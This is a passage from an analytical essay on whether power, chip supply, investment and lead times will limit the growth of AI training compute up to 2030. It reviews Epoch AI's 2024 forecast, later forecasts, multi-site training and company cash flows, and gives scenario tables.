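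The first serious evidence that demand may not use up the savings has appeared in the past few weeks. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say that some AI start-ups may have rented too many. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that Anthropic has returned chips and that SpaceX has cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11.

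Those reports do not yet show that efficiency has caught up with demand. SpaceX's new rate is close to the late-November market price of a B300, so its old rate may have been too high. Anthropic had been paying extra for short-term capacity and would want to return it once cheaper long-term capacity arrived. The new US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies may also have freed some servers in the same weeks, which would lower rents without any change in efficiency or total demand.

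## What the limits imply for growth to 2030

Most forecasts of AI's physical growth focus on how large a single training run could be in 2030, because developers have long made better models by training them with more computation. Forecasters usually estimate the largest run that each scarce input would allow, then take the smallest of these estimates. Epoch AI used this method in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* in August 2024, and several later forecasts build on that work.

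The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2e25 (a 2 followed by 25 zeros). The largest runs were growing about fourfold a year. At that rate they would reach 2e29 operations in 2030, ten thousand times as many as GPT-4 took.

### Taking the smallest limit

Epoch AI considered four limits: power, chips, data and a "latency wall". Data is a limit because a larger model needs more text, images or other material to learn from. The latency wall exists because training steps have to follow one another, and each step takes some minimum time however many chips share the work, so a run of a given duration has a maximum size.

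| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (operations) | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 | 5e28 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 | 2e29 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e | 1e29 to 5e30 | 9e29 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3e30 |
| Latency | not applicable | 3e30 to 1e32 | 2e31 |

The middle values are geometric means, except the one for chips, which is Epoch AI's own central estimate of 100 million H100e for one run. Epoch AI concludes that power is still the smallest limit if developers can spread a run over several sites, and that it allows 2e29 operations. This figure happens to match the trend.

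The power a run of that size needs follows from a comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4e25 operations and 27 megawatts:

- size: 2e29 ÷ 4e25 = 5,000 times as large
- savings: 4 (more efficient chips) × 2 (8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic) × 3 (a longer run) = 24
- power: 27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch AI expected US data centres to have 90 GW of capacity in 2030, with 60 GW used for other work and 30 GW left for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would get about 8 GW.

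Using the smallest median estimate as the overall limit slightly overstates the chance that a training run of that size will be possible. If power and chips each had an independent 50% chance of allowing a run of a given size, the chance that both would allow it would be only 25%. Epoch AI offset this by using cautious supply estimates. For power, it counted only the growth that utilities and outside analysts already expected.

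### How the 2024 inputs have held up

That caution about power turned out to be excessive. The chips sold worldwide by the end of 2026 will need about 50 GW for computing equipment, 21 GW for those sold by the end of 2025 and 29 GW for those sold in 2026. If half of them are in the United States, as Epoch AI assumed in a later study, American AI capacity is already about 25 GW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found three-quarters of the capacity in its data there, which would make it 37 GW. Either way, the United States is reaching the 30 GW forecast for 2030 about three years early, though some of these chips will still be waiting for installation at the end of the year.

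| Input | Assumption in August 2024 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US power capacity for AI | 30 GW in 2030 | roughly 25 to 37 GW |
| Largest single site | 1 to 5 GW by 2030 | about 1.3 GW |
| Growth in chip production | 30% to 100% a year | packaging capacity up 87% in 2025 and 29% to 86% in 2026 |
| World stock of chips | 100 million H100e for a 2e29 run | about 50 million H100e |
| Chip efficiency | up 28% a year | up a little under 30% a year |
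| Share of capacity in one run | 26% of US AI capacity | about 2.5% of world capacity in 2025 |
| Length of the largest runs | about 7 months in 2030 | about 2 months in 2025 |

The 100 million H100e in this table is the world stock needed for one developer to carry out a run of 2e29 operations. Such a run needs about 20 million H100e, and Epoch AI assumed that one developer could get at most a fifth of world supply. The figure is separate from Epoch AI's central estimate for one run. At its recent growth rate, the world stock would pass 100 million in the second half of 2027.

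The assumptions about how developers would use their chips have been much less accurate. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the largest runs used about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity in 2025. At that share, the largest run would use 1.25 GW of a 50 GW supply. Most computing goes to serving users and to experiments, so a much larger supply hasn't led to an equally large run. However, developers could raise this share quickly if they thought a huge run was worth the money.

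The assumption that training runs will get longer also looks weak. In Epoch AI's data, training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and contributed about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. But a run longer than about nine months makes little sense, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods. *AI in 2030* cites reports that the largest runs had settled at around two months. If they stay near Llama's 72 days, a run of 2e29 operations would need 17 GW instead of 5.6 GW.

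The forecast's main result is harder to check than its inputs. Epoch AI has little data on how closed models have been trained since early 2025, so nobody outside the companies that train them knows whether the largest training runs are still growing fourfold a year.

### Later forecasts

Pilz and colleagues studied whole computing sites instead of training runs. They collected data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and fitted trends to those that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Computing speed grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6-fold. Each year, cost also grew 1.9-fold and power use doubled. They extended these trends from the leading system of March 2025, Colossus 1, which had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion and drew 300 MW. By 2030, the leading system would need about 9 GW. They named power as the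 likely main constraint because no industrial facility today uses close to that much.

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, assumes that training computation will keep growing four- to fivefold a year while training runs lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year, so power has to grow faster than it would if runs lengthened more quickly. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extends the trends in computation, power and investment together, and treats investors' willingness to pay as the main uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature for governments. It expects neither energy nor chip production to stop the growth of training before 2030, provided investment continues.

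| Forecast | What it covers | Result for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, April 2025 | largest single site | 2 million chips, $200 billion, 9 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 | largest run; all AI | 4 to 16 GW; over 100 GW |
| *AI in 2030*, September 2025 | largest run | 1e29 operations, about 10 GW |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | largest run | power for about 10 GW; chips for up to 100,000 times GPT-4 |

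The agreement between these forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks because they aren't fully independent. Epoch AI contributed to the first three, and Bengio and colleagues repeat the 4 to 16 GW range and the estimate that one company holds 10% to 40% of the world's AI chips. The EPRI study also describes only demand and doesn't model whether anyone can supply the power.

Growth has so far been faster than these trends. Extrapolating Pilz and colleagues' growth rate from March 2025 gives a leading site of about 1 million H100e today, but Colossus 2 has an estimated 1.5 million. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa could reach 3.5 million H100e. Meta's Hyperion site could reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. That would return the largest site's computing capacity to its trend of 3.3-fold growth a year,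 but Epoch AI notes that planned sites are more likely to open late than early.

### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get 6 GW at one site can divide a training run among several. Each site holds a full copy of the model, processes its own part of each batch of training text, and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The sites combine these results over fibre-optic cables and apply the same update to every copy before the next batch begins.

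The cost in time depends on how long this exchange takes compared with the calculation. Epoch AI's 2024 study imagines an 11,000-kilometre loop of cable linking the main US data centres. A common rule of thumb gives a model about 20 training tokens per parameter, with six operations for each parameter and token. A run of 2e29 operations then trains a model with 41 trillion parameters. With 20 million H100e at 40% of peak speed, and batches of 60 million tokens, each step takes:

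- calculation: 6 × 41 trillion × 60 million ≈ 1.5e22 operations, or about 0.9 seconds
- moving the data: 16 bits × 41 trillion ≈ 660 trillion bits, or 0.03 to 0.16 seconds at the 4,000 to 20,000 trillion bits a second that Epoch AI expects between sites by 2030
- signal delay: two trips around the loop, or 0.11 seconds

If the chips sat idle during the exchange, the run would take 15% to 30% longer. Software can reduce this delay by sending some results while the chips are still calculating others. The links must still be very fast, since a single large 2024 network switch would have needed almost 13 seconds per step.

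Linking data centres with fibre costs little compared with the chips inside them. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who said Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. Jensen Huang has put the cost of AI capacity at up to $50 billion a gigawatt. At that upper figure, spending $10 billion on fibre would add 2% to the cost of a 10 GW network.

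Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10 GW training run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Google trained its first Gemini model across more than one data centre, but clusters that span several campuses were still uncommon in mid-2026. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they spread runs this widely. The shift towards reinforcement learning may make spreading runs out easier, because much of that work consists of models attempting problems, which distant sites can do with little communication.

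Splitting a training run across several sites takes the same total power and at least as many chips as using one site, and each site needs its own permits, substation and protection against theft of the model. Splitting therefore helps when local grids are full and the country has spare capacity elsewhere, but it does not ease a worldwide shortage of turbines or memory.

### Longer waits at larger scales

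Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an essay by Edelman and Ho (2025), gives the most developed argument for a slowdown. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. Around $300 billion of computing requires new leading-edge fabs, which take four to five years. Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds about a year to the lead time.

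Edelman and Ho also argue that investors don't know what returns to expect, so they prefer to pay for one stage and see how it does before deciding on the next. Longer waits therefore delay each decision. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. That rate would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect one around 2035.

The five-year slip depends heavily on the claim about investors. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 factors of ten. The essay usually assumes a delay of one year for each factor of ten, so longer waits alone would add a little under two years and give a date of about 2032. The date reaches 2035 only if the delays accumulate from one stage to the next. The essay is also inconsistent about the length of the delay, since near the end it treats eight months per factor of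 ten as its main estimate and four as plausible.

Investors haven't behaved this way so far. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI later traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan, much of it raised before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. The lenders and Broadcom describe their part of the plan as the first deal on a platform meant to finance more than 20 GW by 2028. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold rate in the essay. Construction has also been quick. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI.

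The part of the argument about physical limits has held up better, given the waits for large turbines and new fabs. Edelman and Ho also acknowledge that if developers give training runs a larger share of total computing, those runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in the total slows.

The research firm Gartner warned in June 2026 that access to power, rather than chips, might be the limit by 2030 (Amir, 2026, *Could data center growth halt by 2030?*). TSMC's checks this autumn pointed to chips as the tighter limit. Both could be right, because orders for packaging tools and memory lines can raise chip output within a year or two, while a power plant without a reserved turbine has to wait until the next decade.

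### When spending outgrows cash

A shortage of money may slow AI growth before shortages of electricity or chips do. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. Spending had been growing 70% a year and cash flow 23%. The two trends crossed around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that spending had already overtaken cash flow in the second quarter.

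On Epoch AI's trends, Oracle had crossed by mid-2026 and Amazon was crossing then, while Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in 2028. The cash Amazon had left after investment fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March, from about $26 billion the year before, according to The Next Web (2026). Analysts' forecasts of the five companies' spending in 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

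The five companies can spend more than their cash flow. All are profitable, and FactSet (2026) describes how they are turning to debt, new shares and leases. AI revenue is also growing much faster than 23% a year, which could raise their cash flow. But lenders can refuse, and a company that depends on them has less control over its plans than one that pays from its own profits.

The capacity of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year, which matches spending growth of 70% combined with a 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar (1.70 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5). If spending could grow only as fast as cash flow, at 23% a year, that capacity would grow about 1.8-fold a year (1.23 × 1.49 ≈ 1.8).

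Total AI investment will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have used up their headroom, sustaining their fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, which only an economy that AI had already begun to transform could afford. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, reaches a similar view from the cost of single systems, which it estimates is rising 2.35-fold a year. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, costs $22 to $28 billion. On that trend, its successors would cost $120 to $155 billion in 2028 and $670 to $850 billion in 2030, the 2030 figure being about as much as the five big cloud companies are spending on everything this year.

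### How much a delay or slower growth would cost

In the table's base case, the world has 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 and the stock triples every year, as it did in 2025. In the second case, the stock only doubles every year. In the third, power arrives a year late, so the chips running at the end of 2030 are those sold by the end of 2029. The last column gives the yearly gain from better models and serving software needed to make up the difference from the base case, where that gain is assumed to be about threefold.

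| Case | Running at the end of 2030 (million H100e) | Share of the first case | Yearly efficiency gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips triple yearly, power on time | 4,050 | 100% | 3.0 times |
| Chips triple yearly, power a year late | 1,350 | 33% | 3.9 times |
| Chips double yearly, power on time | 800 | 20% | 4.5 times |
| Chips double yearly, power a year late | 400 | 10% | 5.4 times |

Slower chip growth reduces capacity more than a one-year delay in power supply does, because its effect compounds. A delay matters less when growth is slow. If the chip stock doubles each year, a one-year delay halves capacity in 2030, and efficiency would have to improve 3.6-fold a year instead of threefold to compensate. Estimates of the efficiency gain are uncertain by more than this difference.

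The first case is unrealistic, however. The next table shows what each growth rate would require if new chips do 29% more work per watt each year. The lower spending figure assumes that $1 trillion buys this year's 33 million H100e and that performance per dollar rises 40% a year. The higher one uses Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt.

| Yearly growth of the stock | Stock at the end of 2030 (million H100e) | Power for computing equipment | Investment in 2030 |
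|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4,050 | about 1,500 GW | $21 to $42 trillion |
| 2 times | 800 | about 340 GW | $3 to $6 trillion |
| 1.6 times | 330 | about 165 GW | $1 to $2 trillion |

Tripling every year would take more than the roughly 1,200 GW that all the power plants in the United States can produce. Even doubling every year would take more than three times the 100 GW that EPRI and Epoch AI called plausible for 2030. McKinsey's projection of 156 GW, which The Information cites, fits growth of about 1.6-fold a year. Power forecasts have been too low before, so growth could well be faster. But the recent rate of more than 2.5-fold a year almost certainly can't last until 2030.

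The largest training run could still reach 2e29 operations. It would need about 20 million H100e for five months, which is 6% of the world's stock in the slowest case and a smaller share than OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. Finishing in two months would take nearly 50 million, or 15%, and very few developers could spare that many from serving paying customers.
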